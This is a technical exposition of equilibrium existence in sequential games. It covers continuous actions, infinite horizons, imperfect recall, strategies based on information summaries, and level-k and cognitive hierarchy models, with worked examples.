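A signalling game that goes back to van Damme and Manelli has a Nash equilibrium but no sequentially rational one. Player 1's type t is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Player 1 chooses a number a between −1 and 1, then player 2 sees a and chooses b, either −1 or 1. Player 1 gets −|t − b + a| and player 2 gets ab, so player 2 wants b to match the sign of a, while player 1 wants b to equal t and a to be as close to 0 as possible.

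If a must be a multiple of 1/n, there is an equilibrium in which type 1 plays 1/n, type −1 plays −1/n, and player 2 matches the sign. As n grows, both choices converge to 0, where player 2 can no longer tell the types apart. Player 1's payoff is −1/n along the sequence but drops to an average of −1 when both types play exactly 0. The proof by contradiction fails here because it needs payoffs to be continuous in the strategies.

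According to Greinecker and colleagues, games with finitely many actions but a continuum of types may have no equilibrium, or even no approximate one.

### Myerson and Reny's concept

Myerson and Reny work with the infinite game directly and allow small errors. In a conditional ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing the rest of their plan after any set of signals that has positive probability. In a finite game, strategies belong to a sequential equilibrium exactly when, for every ε > 0, there are fully mixed conditional ε-equilibria arbitrarily close to them. This characterisation does not involve beliefs, which makes it easier to extend.

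The difficulty is finding a substitute for fully mixed strategies. Giving positive probability to every interval of actions, however short, is not enough. Suppose chance draws θ uniformly from 0 to 1, player 1 sees θ and chooses x, and player 2 sees both and chooses y. Each player gets 1 if all three numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. If both players ignore what they see and pick numbers uniformly at random, every interval has positive probability. But x equals θ with probability zero, so checking optimality only at events with positive probability misses player 2's failure to match when x does equal θ. The strategies pass this check with a payoff of 0, although they are not subgame-perfect.

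Myerson and Reny therefore use a family of perturbations. For each whole number n and each finite set F of actions, players follow their original strategies with probability 1 − 1/n and otherwise pick at random from F. No single perturbation gives every action positive probability, but as n and F grow, each action has positive probability once F has grown to include it. This kind of generalised sequence is called a net.

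Trembles must apply to chance's moves as well as the players'. Suppose chance draws θ uniformly from 0 to 1, and player 1 chooses either −1 or a number from 0 to 1. Player 2 sees player 1's number, or θ if player 1 chose −1. Player 1's payoff is always highest at −1, so player 2 should assume that the number came from chance. But chance produces any particular number, such as 0.3, with probability zero, so if only the players tremble, a signal of 0.3 can have positive probability only because player 1 might choose it by mistake. Player 2 would then infer after every possible signal that player 1 had deviated, despite being certain beforehand that player 1 would not.

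A list of strategies is a perfect conditional ε-equilibrium if there is a net of perturbed strategies and chance probabilities that converges to that list and the game's original chance probabilities, where every action and almost every chance outcome eventually has positive probability and each member of the net is a conditional ε-equilibrium. In finite games where every chance move has positive probability, the limits of perfect conditional ε-equilibria as ε goes to zero are exactly the strategies of sequential equilibria.

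Fudenberg and Tirole's definition excluded beliefs that treat a player's action as evidence about something that player doesn't know, but trembles by chance can bring them back. Suppose chance draws θ₁ and θ₂ independently and uniformly from −1 to 3. Player 1 sees θ₁ and chooses x = −1 or 1. Player 2 sees x and chooses y = −1 or 1. Player 1 gets xy and player 2 gets θ₂y. Since θ₂ averages 1 and nobody sees it, player 2 should always choose 1, and so should player 1. But there is a perfect conditional ε-equilibrium in which player 1 almost always chooses −1, because player 2 would respond to x = 1 with y = −1. This equilibrium relies on a tremble in which chance makes both θ₁ and θ₂ equal to −1, so that player 2 takes x = 1 as evidence that θ₂ is −1. Myerson and Reny remove it by requiring chance to perturb the two numbers independently and only to nearby values.

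Their existence theorem covers regular projective games, which have finitely many players and periods. The main conditions are:

- Each player's signal is a list of some of the earlier actions and chance outcomes, with nothing combined or blurred.
- The sets of actions and chance outcomes are compact, and the available actions do not depend on the history.
- Payoffs are continuous.
- Chance outcomes have a continuous density relative to independent draws, and outcomes with zero density are separated from the others.

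Every such game has a perfect conditional ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, even with the restriction on how chance trembles. The class includes all finite multi-stage games and many signalling games with continuous actions. It excludes the game with the signal x^θ, because that signal combines x and θ into one number.

The signalling game with types −1 and 1 is in the class, so its strategies need not converge as ε goes to zero. Myerson and Reny instead take the limit of the probabilities of outcomes, which exists in every regular projective game. If type 1 plays a = 1/n and n goes to infinity, the limit assigns probability 1/2 to the event that a lies between 0 and δ, for every positive δ. No number lies in all of these intervals, so the limit is not countably additive and no strategies can produce it.

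### Noisy observation

Greinecker and colleagues obtain limits in actual strategies by restricting information. They assume that each signal has a probability density that varies continuously with past actions, so a small change in an action changes the distribution of signals only slightly. This assumption rules out both of their counterexamples, but also any game in which a player exactly observes another's choice from a continuum.

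Under this assumption, one can treat the signals as uninformative draws from a fixed distribution and multiply the payoffs by the density of the signals that occur. Suppose player 2 sees whether player 1 went left or right, and the signal is correct with probability c. In the transformed game, each signal has probability 1/2 whatever player 1 does, and payoffs are multiplied by 2c after a correct signal and by 2(1 − c) after a wrong one. Expected payoffs stay the same, and they become continuous in a suitable description of the strategies.

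The existence proof then resembles the finite one. For each period τ in which a player moves, there is a probability 1/n^τ that the player must, until τ, follow a strategy that gives every interval of actions positive probability, and chooses freely from then on. With the remaining probability, the player chooses freely throughout. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium for each n. At an information set in period τ, only the constraints that last beyond τ can make play suboptimal, and they account for at most 1/n of the probability of reaching that information set. The loss from suboptimal play goes to zero as n grows, and a subsequence of the strategies converges to a sequential equilibrium in the sense of Greinecker and colleagues. In finite games, their definition selects the same strategies as Kreps and Wilson's.

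The concept also makes useful predictions. When one firm chooses its output first and a rival observes it exactly, the first firm earns more than if both chose at the same time. Giovanni Maggi showed in 1999 that certain kinds of noise in the observation destroy this advantage in every Nash equilibrium without randomisation. Greinecker and colleagues prove that if the range of possible signals is narrow enough, the first firm keeps almost all of the advantage in every sequential equilibrium. Those equilibria must therefore involve randomisation.

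Neither approach fully yields a PBE. Myerson and Reny can attach beliefs to each ε-equilibrium, but the strategies may have no limit. Greinecker and colleagues obtain limiting strategies, but without limiting beliefs that guarantee those strategies are exactly sequentially rational.

### Infinitely many periods

With finitely many actions but no last period, players can still give every action a minimum probability, but later steps of the proof can fail. The one-deviation argument starts from the last information set where two plans differ, and there may be no such set. Payoffs may also jump in the limit. Suppose a single player can stop in any period t for a payoff of 1 − 1/t, and gets 0 by never stopping. If the game ends after m periods, the best plan is to wait until period m. As m grows, the payoffs of these plans approach 1, but the plans converge to never stopping, which pays 0. The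 infinite game has no best plan.

This cannot happen if late payoffs matter little. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, use this fact in a model of a market where traders take turns indefinitely. Each trader can pay for a signal about an asset's value and then announces a prediction. When traders may announce any number in an interval, the paper does not establish that an equilibrium exists. For finite lists of signals and announcements it proves that a PBE exists, adapting a method by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine:

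1. Cut the game off after period m, so that traders can then only repeat the last announcement and buy nothing. This game is effectively finite, so it has a PBE.
2. Let w be the most that any change of strategy after period m can alter a player's payoff in the original game. The PBE of the shortened game is then an approximate PBE of the original, in which nobody can gain more than w.
3. Take convergent subsequences of strategies and beliefs for one period after another, as in the finite proof. There are now infinitely many subsequences, and choosing one term from each in turn gives a sequence that converges in every period.
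4. Apply the same contradiction as before, with w in place of the loss from the minimum probabilities. Since w goes to zero, no player can gain in the limit.

For example, if payoffs in each period vary by at most 3 and players discount each period by a factor of 0.9, then w is at most 30 · 0.9^m. This is about 0.15 for m = 50 and 0.0008 for m = 100.

Here w measures payoffs discounted to the start of the game. The appendix by Galanis and Mikhalishchev instead discounts a continuation payoff only to the current period. Then w does not shrink as m grows, because a change made after period m can matter as much as an early one. Discounting all payoffs to the start makes w shrink without changing which plan is best at any information set.

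### Players who forget

Perfect recall ensures that a player's own earlier actions cancel out of their beliefs, so an equilibrium among agents is also one among players. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) discusses a one-player game by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in which this fails. The player sees whether a coin has landed left or right, and can stop for a payoff of 2 or go on. A player who goes on forgets how the coin landed and must name a side. If the coin landed left, "left" pays 3 and "right" pays −6. If it landed right, "left" pays −2 and "right" pays 4.

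The best plan is to stop after left, go on after right, and say "right", for an expected payoff of 3. None of the three agents can improve on this plan by deviating alone. But sequential rationality also lets a player revise the whole continuation. The best continuation is to go on and say "left" after left, and to go on and say "right" after right. The player names a side at a single information set, so no strategy can do both, and the game has no sequential equilibrium under the standard definition. Halpern and Pass object to the revision itself, because the player would need to remember the coin to say "left" after one result and "right" after the other.

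A worse problem arises if a path can pass through the same information set twice. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a driver must leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot tell the exits apart or remember passing one. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving on to the end pays 1. If the driver leaves with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

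4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p²

The payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. The proof with Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply here because it requires the payoff to be linear in p.

Under the best plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3. Scaling these probabilities to add up to 1 gives a belief of 3/5 that the driver is at the first exit. With that belief, a driver who can revise p for the rest of the trip would choose 2/3 instead of 1/3. Halpern and Pass conclude that no sequential equilibrium exists with beliefs of this kind. Their payoff formula leaves one candidate, p = 5/9, for which the belief is 9/13 and the best revised p is again 5/9. But this plan has an expected payoff of only 32/27, or about 1.19, at the start of the trip, so it is not even a Nash equilibrium.

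Halpern and Pass propose that players choose their strategies before the game and commit to them. The strategies must still be optimal off the path, but only compared with alternatives that respect the information sets. They also redefine a belief as the probability of reaching a point at some time, given that play reaches the information set. Beliefs therefore need not add up to 1, and the driver's are 1 and 2/3. In games with perfect recall, their definition agrees with the standard one.

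Forgetful players may also need more kinds of randomisation. Hillas and Kvasov, in *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall*, adapt a zero-sum example by Harold Kuhn. A coin toss decides which player moves first, and that player chooses In or Out. A player who chooses Out loses 1 to the other. After In, player 1 chooses S or D without remembering who moved first. If player 1 moved first, player 1 gains 2 from S and loses 2 from D. If player 2 moved first, player 1 loses 2 from S and gains 2 from D.

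Player 1 wants to combine In with S, or Out with D. In the only equilibrium, player 1 mixes these two plans with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, which guarantees an expected payoff of 3/8. In a behaviour strategy, player 1 randomizes the two choices independently and so cannot coordinate them. If player 1 enters with probability x and plays S with probability z, the expected payoff is (1 − x)(1/2 − 2z) when player 2 enters and x(2z − 1/2) when player 2 stays out. These can't both be positive, so no behaviour strategy guarantees more than 0, and there is no equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

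Hillas and Kvasov argue that the original definitions of sequential and perfect equilibrium are wrong for such games, even though one can apply them word for word. Their new definitions let players coordinate choices across information sets. Hillas and Kvasov aim to preserve the familiar result that every perfect equilibrium is a sequential equilibrium and every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Mixed strategies are enough if no path meets an information set twice. Otherwise, as in the driver's problem, players may need to randomise over behaviour strategies.

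Most of the existence argument still works if players can mix over behaviour strategies. Halpern and Pass change Selten's definition of perfect equilibrium only by allowing these mixtures, and prove that every finite game has a perfect equilibrium, with or without perfect recall. Steve Alpern showed that players in any finite game need to mix over only a bounded number of behaviour strategies, so fixed-point and limit arguments still apply even though the space of mixtures looks infinite-dimensional.

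### Strategies that use only a summary

In a long game, a strategy that depends on everything a player has seen may be too complicated to use. A single decision-maker can often rely on a summary, such as the current state of the system, without doing any worse. Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, study when players in a finite game can do the same. Players still remember everything they have seen, so a strategy based on a summary must be a best reply even when compared with strategies that use their full memory.

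Tang and colleagues give two conditions for summaries of players' information that do not depend on the players' strategies. Roughly, information is mutually sufficient if each player loses nothing by using a summary when the others use theirs. A sequential equilibrium in such strategies then always exists, although it may not reproduce every payoff possible with full information. Unilaterally sufficient information meets a stronger condition, that a player loses nothing whatever the others base their strategies on. It preserves all the payoffs of Nash and sequential equilibria but can lose some payoffs of weak PBE, and they report a similar result for Watson's version of PBE.

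Existence is harder to guarantee when the summary is a belief, because beliefs depend on the strategies. Ouyang and colleagues study games in which each player privately observes part of the system and everyone sees all actions. Players' strategies may depend on their private information and on the belief about the hidden parts derived from public information. If a solution exists at every stage, working backwards from the last period gives an equilibrium in such strategies.

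A variant of the entry game shows why there may be no solution. Suppose a public coin toss decides whether the government pays an entrant 0.6 or 0.9, whatever player 2 does. The strong type loses only 1/2 in a fight, which is less than either payment, so it always enters. As in the original game, the weak type must enter half the time, so b is 1/2 in both cases. To keep the weak type indifferent, player 2 must yield with probability 7/15 when the payment is 0.6 and 11/30 when it is 0.9. A strategy that depends only on b cannot give two different probabilities for the same b. The full game has an equilibrium, but only because player 2's strategy can depend on the payment, which affects neither player 2's payoff nor the belief.

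Ouyang and colleagues proved existence for a subclass of their games with finite action sets, and conjectured that it holds more generally. Tang and colleagues report that a later example, from work on games between teams, disproves the conjecture. They also give a counterexample showing that another well-known summary, which combines such a belief with compressed private information, does not guarantee existence either. They leave open whether any summary that depends on the players' strategies can guarantee at least one equilibrium, or preserve all the equilibria that exist with full memory.

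## How level-k strategies are built in a sequential game

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires strategies and beliefs that fit each other, which is why its existence proofs need a fixed point. Level-k reasoning builds strategies one step at a time instead. It starts from a fixed level-0 rule, which describes how someone plays without thinking about the other players. The usual rule gives every available action the same probability. A level-1 player best responds to opponents who follow the level-0 rule, a level-2 player best responds to level-1 opponents, and so on:

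σᵏ(i) = player i's best response when all the others play σᵏ⁻¹

In a game with types, σᵏ(i) specifies what each type of player i does. A player with several best actions usually randomises equally among them, so each player has exactly one strategy at each level. The strategies at each level are built from those already fixed at the level below, so the construction is not circular.

Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson (1994, 1995) and Rosemarie Nagel (1995) introduced the level-k model to explain how people play in experiments. In Nagel's guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction p of the average wins. Level-0 guesses average 50, so a level-k player guesses 50pᵏ. For p = 2/3, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 guess about 33, 22 and 15, while in equilibrium everyone guesses 0.

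Higher levels do not always approach the equilibrium, although they do in the guessing game. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (Schipper and Zhou, 2024) gives a game in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. The first player chooses U or D and the second L or R. Level-1 players choose U and R, level-2 players D and R, level-3 players D and L, and level-4 players U and L. Level-5 players choose U and R again, and the cycle repeats forever.

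### When an opponent does something unexpected

In the guessing game, nobody sees another player's choice before making their own. In a sequential game, players see earlier moves, so a level-k player may observe a move that a level-(k−1) player would never make. The recursion alone does not determine what the level-k player believes after such a move.

In an example game, player 1 first chooses Stop or Go. After Go, player 2 chooses Out, which ends the game, or On, which gives player 1 a final choice between Share and Spoil.

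| Course of play | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 0 |
| Go, Out | 0 | 2 |
| Go, On, Share | 4 | 3 |
| Go, On, Spoil | 0 | 0 |

A level-1 player 1 expects player 2 to choose On half the time, so Go is worth 2 and Stop is better. If the final choice came up, this player would choose Share. A level-1 player 2 expects player 1 to choose Share half the time, so On is worth 1.5 and Out is better.

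A level-2 player 2 is certain that player 1 is level-1 and will stop. If player 1 chooses Go, player 2 has to choose between Out and On while holding a belief that player 1's move has just contradicted.

One solution is for player 2 to keep the belief anyway. Ho and Su (2013), in *A dynamic level-K model in sequential games*, let players improve their guesses about others' levels between repetitions of a game, but hold the guesses fixed during each play. A level-2 player 2 then still treats player 1 as level-1 after Go, expects Share, and chooses On. A level-3 player 1 anticipates this and chooses Go. From level 3 upwards, play follows the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium: Go, On and Share. Sequential rationality involves a similar assumption, since a player who has seen one deviation expects no further deviations. But here player 2 ignores good evidence that player 1 is not level-1.

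In Schipper and Zhou's model of strong level-k thinking, players revise their beliefs during the game. At each information set, a level-k player assigns opponents the highest level below k that could have led there. If no level from 1 to k−1 could have, the player assumes that they follow the level-0 rule. After Go, a level-2 player 2 therefore concludes that player 1 is choosing at random, expects Share only half the time, and chooses Out. A level-2 player 1 chooses Stop because a level-1 player 2 would choose Out. A level-3 player 2 who sees Go therefore also assumes that player 1 is level 0, and the same happens at every higher level. All players from level 1 upwards choose Stop and Out, so the subgame-perfect outcome never occurs.

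In strong level-k thinking, players assume as much sophistication as their opponents' moves allow. A player who dismissed every surprise as a mistake would learn little from it. Schipper and Zhou show that, if the level-0 belief gives every strategy positive probability, every outcome of strong level-k thinking is also possible under ordinary level-k thinking, where players choose complete plans in advance. Strong level-k thinking sometimes rules out more outcomes because it requires a good choice even at information sets a player is certain never to reach, while ordinary level-k thinking gives the player no reason to plan carefully for them.

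### The dynamic cognitive hierarchy

Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, trace the problem to the fact that players in the standard model are certain of their opponents' level and ignore what they see during play. Their solution starts from the cognitive hierarchy, a variant of level-k that Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, in which a level-k player believes that opponents are spread over all levels from 0 to k−1.

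Let p(l) be the true share of level-l players in the population. The prior probability that a level-k player gives to an opponent being level-l is

p(l) / [p(0) + p(1) + … + p(k−1)] if l < k, and 0 otherwise.

This is called a truncated prior. Players are right about the relative numbers of less sophisticated players but wrongly believe that nobody is as sophisticated as they are. Camerer and colleagues suggested a Poisson distribution with a mean of about 1.5 as realistic, which gives the following priors:

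| Player's own level | Opponent is level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| True shares | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The higher a player's level, the closer the prior is to the true shares.

In Lin and Palfrey's dynamic cognitive hierarchy, players update these priors by Bayes' rule after every move they observe, and choose the best continuation given their updated beliefs. They also anticipate how their own beliefs will change later in the game. The model is still solved one level at a time, starting from the lowest, because a level-k player's beliefs depend only on the strategies of lower levels.

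The same move can lead two players to opposite conclusions. In one of Lin and Palfrey's examples, player 1 moves first, going right at level 1 and left at level 2. After left, player 2 can end the game for a payoff of 4 or let player 1 move again. Player 1 then has two actions, one giving player 2 a payoff of 6 and the other a payoff of 3, and does better with the second.

A level-2 player 2 knows that a level-1 opponent would have gone right, so an opponent who goes left must be level-0. Returning the move is then worth 4.5, so player 2 returns it. A level-3 player 2 also considers level-2 opponents. They always go left, while level-0 opponents go left half the time. With the priors in the table, an opponent who goes left is level-2 with probability 9/13 and level-0 with probability 4/13. Returning the move is then worth only about 3.5, so player 2 ends the game.

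In the game with Stop and Go, the dynamic cognitive hierarchy gives the same result as strong level-k thinking. Only level-0 players choose Go, so player 2 chooses Out however rare level-0 players are. Lin and Palfrey give a similar example, in which no player above level 0 takes the subgame-perfect path.

The two models differ if the payoff from Stop is 1 instead of 3. A level-1 player 1 then chooses Go. Under strong level-k thinking, a level-2 player 2 who sees Go is certain of facing a level-1 opponent and chooses On. In the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, the opponent might still be level-0, and player 2 chooses On only if level-0 players are at most four times as common as level-1 players.

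Schipper and Zhou suggest that the cognitive hierarchy may suit situations in which players have had a chance to learn the true share of each level, and that strong level-k thinking may suit new situations. The truncated prior is a demanding assumption for players who are supposed to be limited reasoners, because it requires them to know the exact proportions of players at each lower level.

### Learning about types and levels together

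When players also have types, an opponent's move may be evidence about both their type and their level. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin, 2022) extends the model to games in which everyone sees all actions after each stage. Fudenberg and Tirole used this class of games for their main definition of PBE. In Lin's model, types and levels are drawn independently of each other.

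With a single opponent, let F(θ) be the prior probability of type θ, given the player's own type, and let P(l) be the truncated prior for level l. Let L(h | θ, l) be the probability that an opponent of type θ and level l would take all the actions that the opponent has taken in the history h. This is the product of the probabilities that the level-l strategy gives to those actions. The player's belief after h is

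μ(θ, l | h) = F(θ) · P(l) · L(h | θ, l) / Σ F(θ′) · P(l′) · L(h | θ′, l′)

where the sum runs over all types θ′ and all levels l′ below the player's own. With several opponents, F is the joint probability of all their types, and the formula contains a factor P · L for each opponent.

Every player at level 1 or above assigns level 0 a positive prior probability, and level-0 players take every available action with positive probability. No information set is therefore off-path, so the denominator in Bayes' rule is never zero and the rule determines every belief.

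The minimum probabilities in the existence proof had the same effect, but those trembles were independent, so one mistake did not change the probability of the next. A level-0 opponent is level-0 for the whole game, so a strange move now makes random moves later more likely. This is why player 2 does not trust player 1 to choose Share in the game with Stop and Go.

Types and levels start out independent, but observed moves usually make beliefs about them correlated. Suppose a seller's product is good or bad with equal probability, and offering a warranty is worthwhile only if the product is good, whatever the buyer does. A level-0 seller offers a warranty half the time, regardless of the product, while a level-1 seller offers one only for a good product. Suppose also that a level-2 buyer initially considers the two levels equally likely.

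| Seller | Before | After a warranty | After no warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good product, level 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Bad product, level 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Good product, level 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bad product, level 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

After the seller offers a warranty, the product is good with probability 3/4. It is certainly good if the seller is level-1 and good with probability 1/2 if the seller is level-0, so the buyer must track type and level jointly. Suppose the seller then pays an unnecessary fee, which no level-1 seller would do. This reveals that the seller is level-0 and that the warranty was uninformative. The probability that the product is good therefore falls to 1/2, even though the fee has nothing to do with the product.

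A level-1 buyer learns nothing from the warranty because they believe all sellers choose at random. Lin also shows that players can rule out opponents' levels as the game goes on, but never their types, because a level-0 opponent of any type could have made the same moves. This result requires all types to have the same available actions and the game to have finitely many periods.

Beliefs about different opponents stay independent if their types are independent. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin, 2025), a later version of the same paper, also shows this. One player's action is then never evidence about another player's type or level, which matches Fudenberg and Tirole's condition that players cannot signal what they do not know. If types are correlated, one can replace them with independent, equally likely types and multiply each player's payoffs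 by the original probability of the others' types given the player's own, without changing the strategies at any level. However, in games with three or more players where actions are not fully observed, beliefs about different opponents' levels can become correlated.

### Choosing the level-0 rule

Every higher level depends, directly or indirectly, on the level-0 rule. In the game with Stop and Go, suppose a level-0 player 2 chooses On with probability q and a level-0 player 1 chooses Share with probability r. A level-1 player 1 then chooses Go if q > 3/4, and a level-1 player 2 chooses On if r > 2/3. Level-1 players therefore follow the subgame-perfect path if q and r are even slightly above these thresholds, but not if level-0 players choose between their actions with equal probability.

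Lin and Palfrey defend equal probabilities mainly because the rule applies to every game in the same way, without game-specific assumptions. It is also neutral about unexplained behaviour. The updating formula works with any level-0 rule that gives every action positive probability, and other researchers have tried rules that favour salient or altruistic actions.

This freedom is a weakness if a researcher chooses the level-0 rule after seeing the data. Schipper and Zhou prove that in any finite game with simultaneous moves, every rationalisable action is a level-1 choice for some level-0 belief. An action is rationalisable if it survives the repeated removal of actions that are not a best response to any belief about the other players' remaining actions. Level-k reasoning therefore gives sharper predictions than rationalisability only if the researcher fixes the level-0 rule in advance.

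### Trees and tables

Even the rule of equal probabilities is ambiguous, because it depends on what counts as one action. Battigalli's *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which both players always get the same payoff. Player 1 chooses D, which pays 2, or C, which gives player 2 the move. Player 2 then chooses d, which pays 0, or c. After c, player 2 chooses again, between a, which pays 7, and b, which pays 0.

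A level-0 player 2 chooses c and then a with probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. C is therefore worth 7/4 to a level-1 player 1, who chooses D. If player 2 instead makes both decisions at once, by choosing among "c and a", "c and b", and d, the possible results are the same, but a level-0 player 2 chooses "c and a" with probability 1/3. C is then worth 7/3, so a level-1 player 1 chooses C.

Higher levels of player 1 choose C in the second version too. In the first version, they choose it only if they assign a probability below 20/21 to player 2 being level-0, because player 2 chooses c and then a at every level from 1 upwards.

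Replacing a game tree with a table of strategies creates a similar difference. The normal form is a table of every complete plan, including what a player would do at information sets the plan itself rules out. In the first version, player 2 has four complete plans: c with a, c with b, d with a, and d with b. The last two always lead to the same result, so the reduced normal form merges them and lists only three.

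Battigalli proves that the cognitive hierarchy gives essentially the same predictions in the tree and in the full normal form, because choosing with equal probabilities at each information set is equivalent to choosing with equal probabilities among complete plans. The predictions differ only in the reduced form, and only because level-0 players there give merged plans too little weight. In the example, they choose d with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2. The predictions agree again if each reduced plan has a probability proportional to the number of complete plans it stands for, here 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

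No correction is needed if every reduced plan stands for the same number of complete plans. This is true whenever no player moves more than once in any play, as in the entry game.

The effect can be large in longer games. In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing sum. A player with three turns has eight complete plans but only four reduced ones: take at the first, second or third turn, or never. A level-0 player passes at the first two turns with probability 1/4 in the tree and 1/2 in the reduced form. Two passes are therefore stronger evidence in the tree that the opponent is not level-0 and will soon take the larger share, which gives the other player a reason to take it first. For a class of centipede games in which the sum grows by a fixed amount at each turn, Lin and Palfrey prove that the dynamic cognitive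 hierarchy predicts that the game ends earlier in the tree than in the reduced form.

Standard level-k reasoning has the same problem with reduced plans, and it can also give different results in the game tree and the full normal form. Battigalli points out that a player who is certain that opponents are level-(k−1) may plan carelessly for moves such opponents would never make, and so may respond poorly if those moves occur.

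A game has the same Nash equilibria whether one uses its tree, its normal form or its reduced normal form, but merging a player's successive moves can change its sequential equilibria. Battigalli concludes that games with the same reduced normal form are still different games, and that one should expect people to play them alike only if a theory of their reasoning implies it.

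## Reasoning levels as private types

A level-2 player best responds to a level-1 opponent, even if the actual opponent is also level-2. Because such predictions can be wrong, level-k strategies need not form an equilibrium of the original game. They form an equilibrium in a larger game where each player's level is private information, like a firm's costs, and players at different levels disagree about the probability that chance assigns each level.

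### The enlarged game

We can enlarge a finite sequential game with perfect recall by making each player's level of reasoning part of their type. A player with type θ in the original game and level k has type (θ, k) in the enlarged game. Chance draws these pairs before play starts, and each player sees only their own.

- A level-0 player follows the level-0 rule, so their moves are in effect chance moves.
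- A player at level k ≥ 1 assigns probability qₖ(l) to an opponent being at level l. This is zero unless l is below k.
- Everyone agrees on the distribution of θ, which does not depend on the levels.

In standard level-k reasoning, qₖ(k−1) = 1. In the cognitive hierarchy, qₖ is the truncated prior. An assessment now consists of a strategy for every pair (θ, k) and beliefs about the opponents' levels, types and past moves. Sequential rationality and Bayes' rule are the same as before, except that each player updates from their own level's prior.

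In the entry game, a level-1 player 1 expects player 2 to yield half the time, so the strong type enters and the weak type stays out. A level-1 player 2 expects both types to enter equally often, keeps the belief of 2/3 in "weak", and fights. Now take a level-2 player 2 in the cognitive hierarchy, with a prior of 0.4 on level 0 and 0.6 on level 1. The information set after In has four points with positive prior probability, instead of two:

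| Player 1's type and level | Prior | Enters with probability | Belief after In |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, level 0 | 2/15 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Weak, level 0 | 4/15 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Strong, level 1 | 3/15 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Weak, level 1 | 6/15 | 0 | 0 |

The total belief in "weak" is 1/3, so this player yields. With the Poisson priors used earlier, the first four levels are:

| Level | Player 1 expects player 2 to yield with probability | Player 1's choice | Player 2's belief in "weak" after In | Player 2's choice |
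|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Only strong enters | 0.67 | Fight |
| 2 | 0.20 | Neither enters | 0.33 | Yield |
| 3 | 0.45 | Only strong enters | 0.33 | Yield |
| 4 | 0.52 | Only strong enters | 0.28 | Yield |

Every choice is optimal given the belief beside it, and every belief follows by Bayes' rule from that level's prior, so the strategies and beliefs form a PBE of the enlarged game. The same holds for Lin and Palfrey's dynamic cognitive hierarchy in general, where no information set is off-path.

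Standard level-k reasoning leaves some information sets with probability zero. A level-3 player 2 is certain that player 1 is level 2 and never enters, so Bayes' rule does not apply after In. Under Schipper and Zhou's rule, player 2 assumes that player 1 has the highest level below 3 that could have entered. This is level 1, where only the strong type enters, so player 2 yields. If player 2 still believes that player 1 is level 2, player 2 may attribute the entry to a mistake by either type, and can therefore fight. Weak PBE permits both beliefs, and each leads to a different equilibrium of the same enlarged game. Level-k models that treat unexpected moves differently therefore differ in their off-path beliefs.

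### No common prior

No common prior, meaning a single distribution over pairs of levels, can produce all these beliefs once players can be at level 2. Suppose one did, and let π(j, k) be the probability that player 1 is at level j and player 2 at level k, with both levels at least 1. If j ≤ k, a level-j player 1 considers player 2's level impossible, so π(j, k) = 0. If j > k, a level-k player 2 considers player 1's level impossible, so again π(j, k) = 0. A level-2 player would then have to be certain that the opponent is at level 0, but both level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy give level 1 a positive probability.

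Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, proves that in simultaneous games a cognitive-hierarchy solution is a Bayesian equilibrium in which each player has a separate prior. Liu gives level-0 players a constant payoff of 0, so that choosing at random is optimal for them. Any other choice would also be optimal, so Liu has to assume separately that the other players expect level-0 players to choose each action with equal probability. The printed formula for the priors requires a distribution over levels below 0, which do not exist. Any distribution will do there, because a level-0 player's beliefs do not affect their choices.

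In this equilibrium, players correctly predict how each lower level behaves and are wrong only about how common the levels are. The equilibrium requirement alone rules out little. Liu uses a theorem by Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi, by which, given some restrictions on beliefs, any outcome compatible with common belief in rationality is an equilibrium outcome for some priors that satisfy those restrictions. The predictions come from the level-0 rule and the assumed priors.

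### Recursion instead of a fixed point

Because players consider only lower levels, the existence proof is short:

1. The level-0 rule is given.
2. Suppose the strategies at all levels below k are already known. For a level-k player, the opponents' moves are then chance moves with known probabilities, so the player faces a one-person decision problem.
3. The problem is finite and the player has perfect recall, so working backwards from the last moves gives an optimal action at every information set. If some moves have probability zero, one first chooses beliefs for them that satisfy the updating condition of the one-deviation principle.
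4. Repeat for level k + 1.

The proof needs neither Kakutani's theorem nor minimum probabilities. It also proves more than the general theorem does. Players above level 0 never need to randomise, whereas every ordinary equilibrium of the coin-hiding game requires it. Given fixed off-path beliefs and a tie-breaking rule, the solution is unique. There can be infinitely many levels, because finding the strategy for any one level takes finitely many steps. Each step is tractable because it involves only one player.

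The recursion works only if the levels can be ordered. If players at two levels each think they might face the other, neither level's strategy can be computed before the other's.

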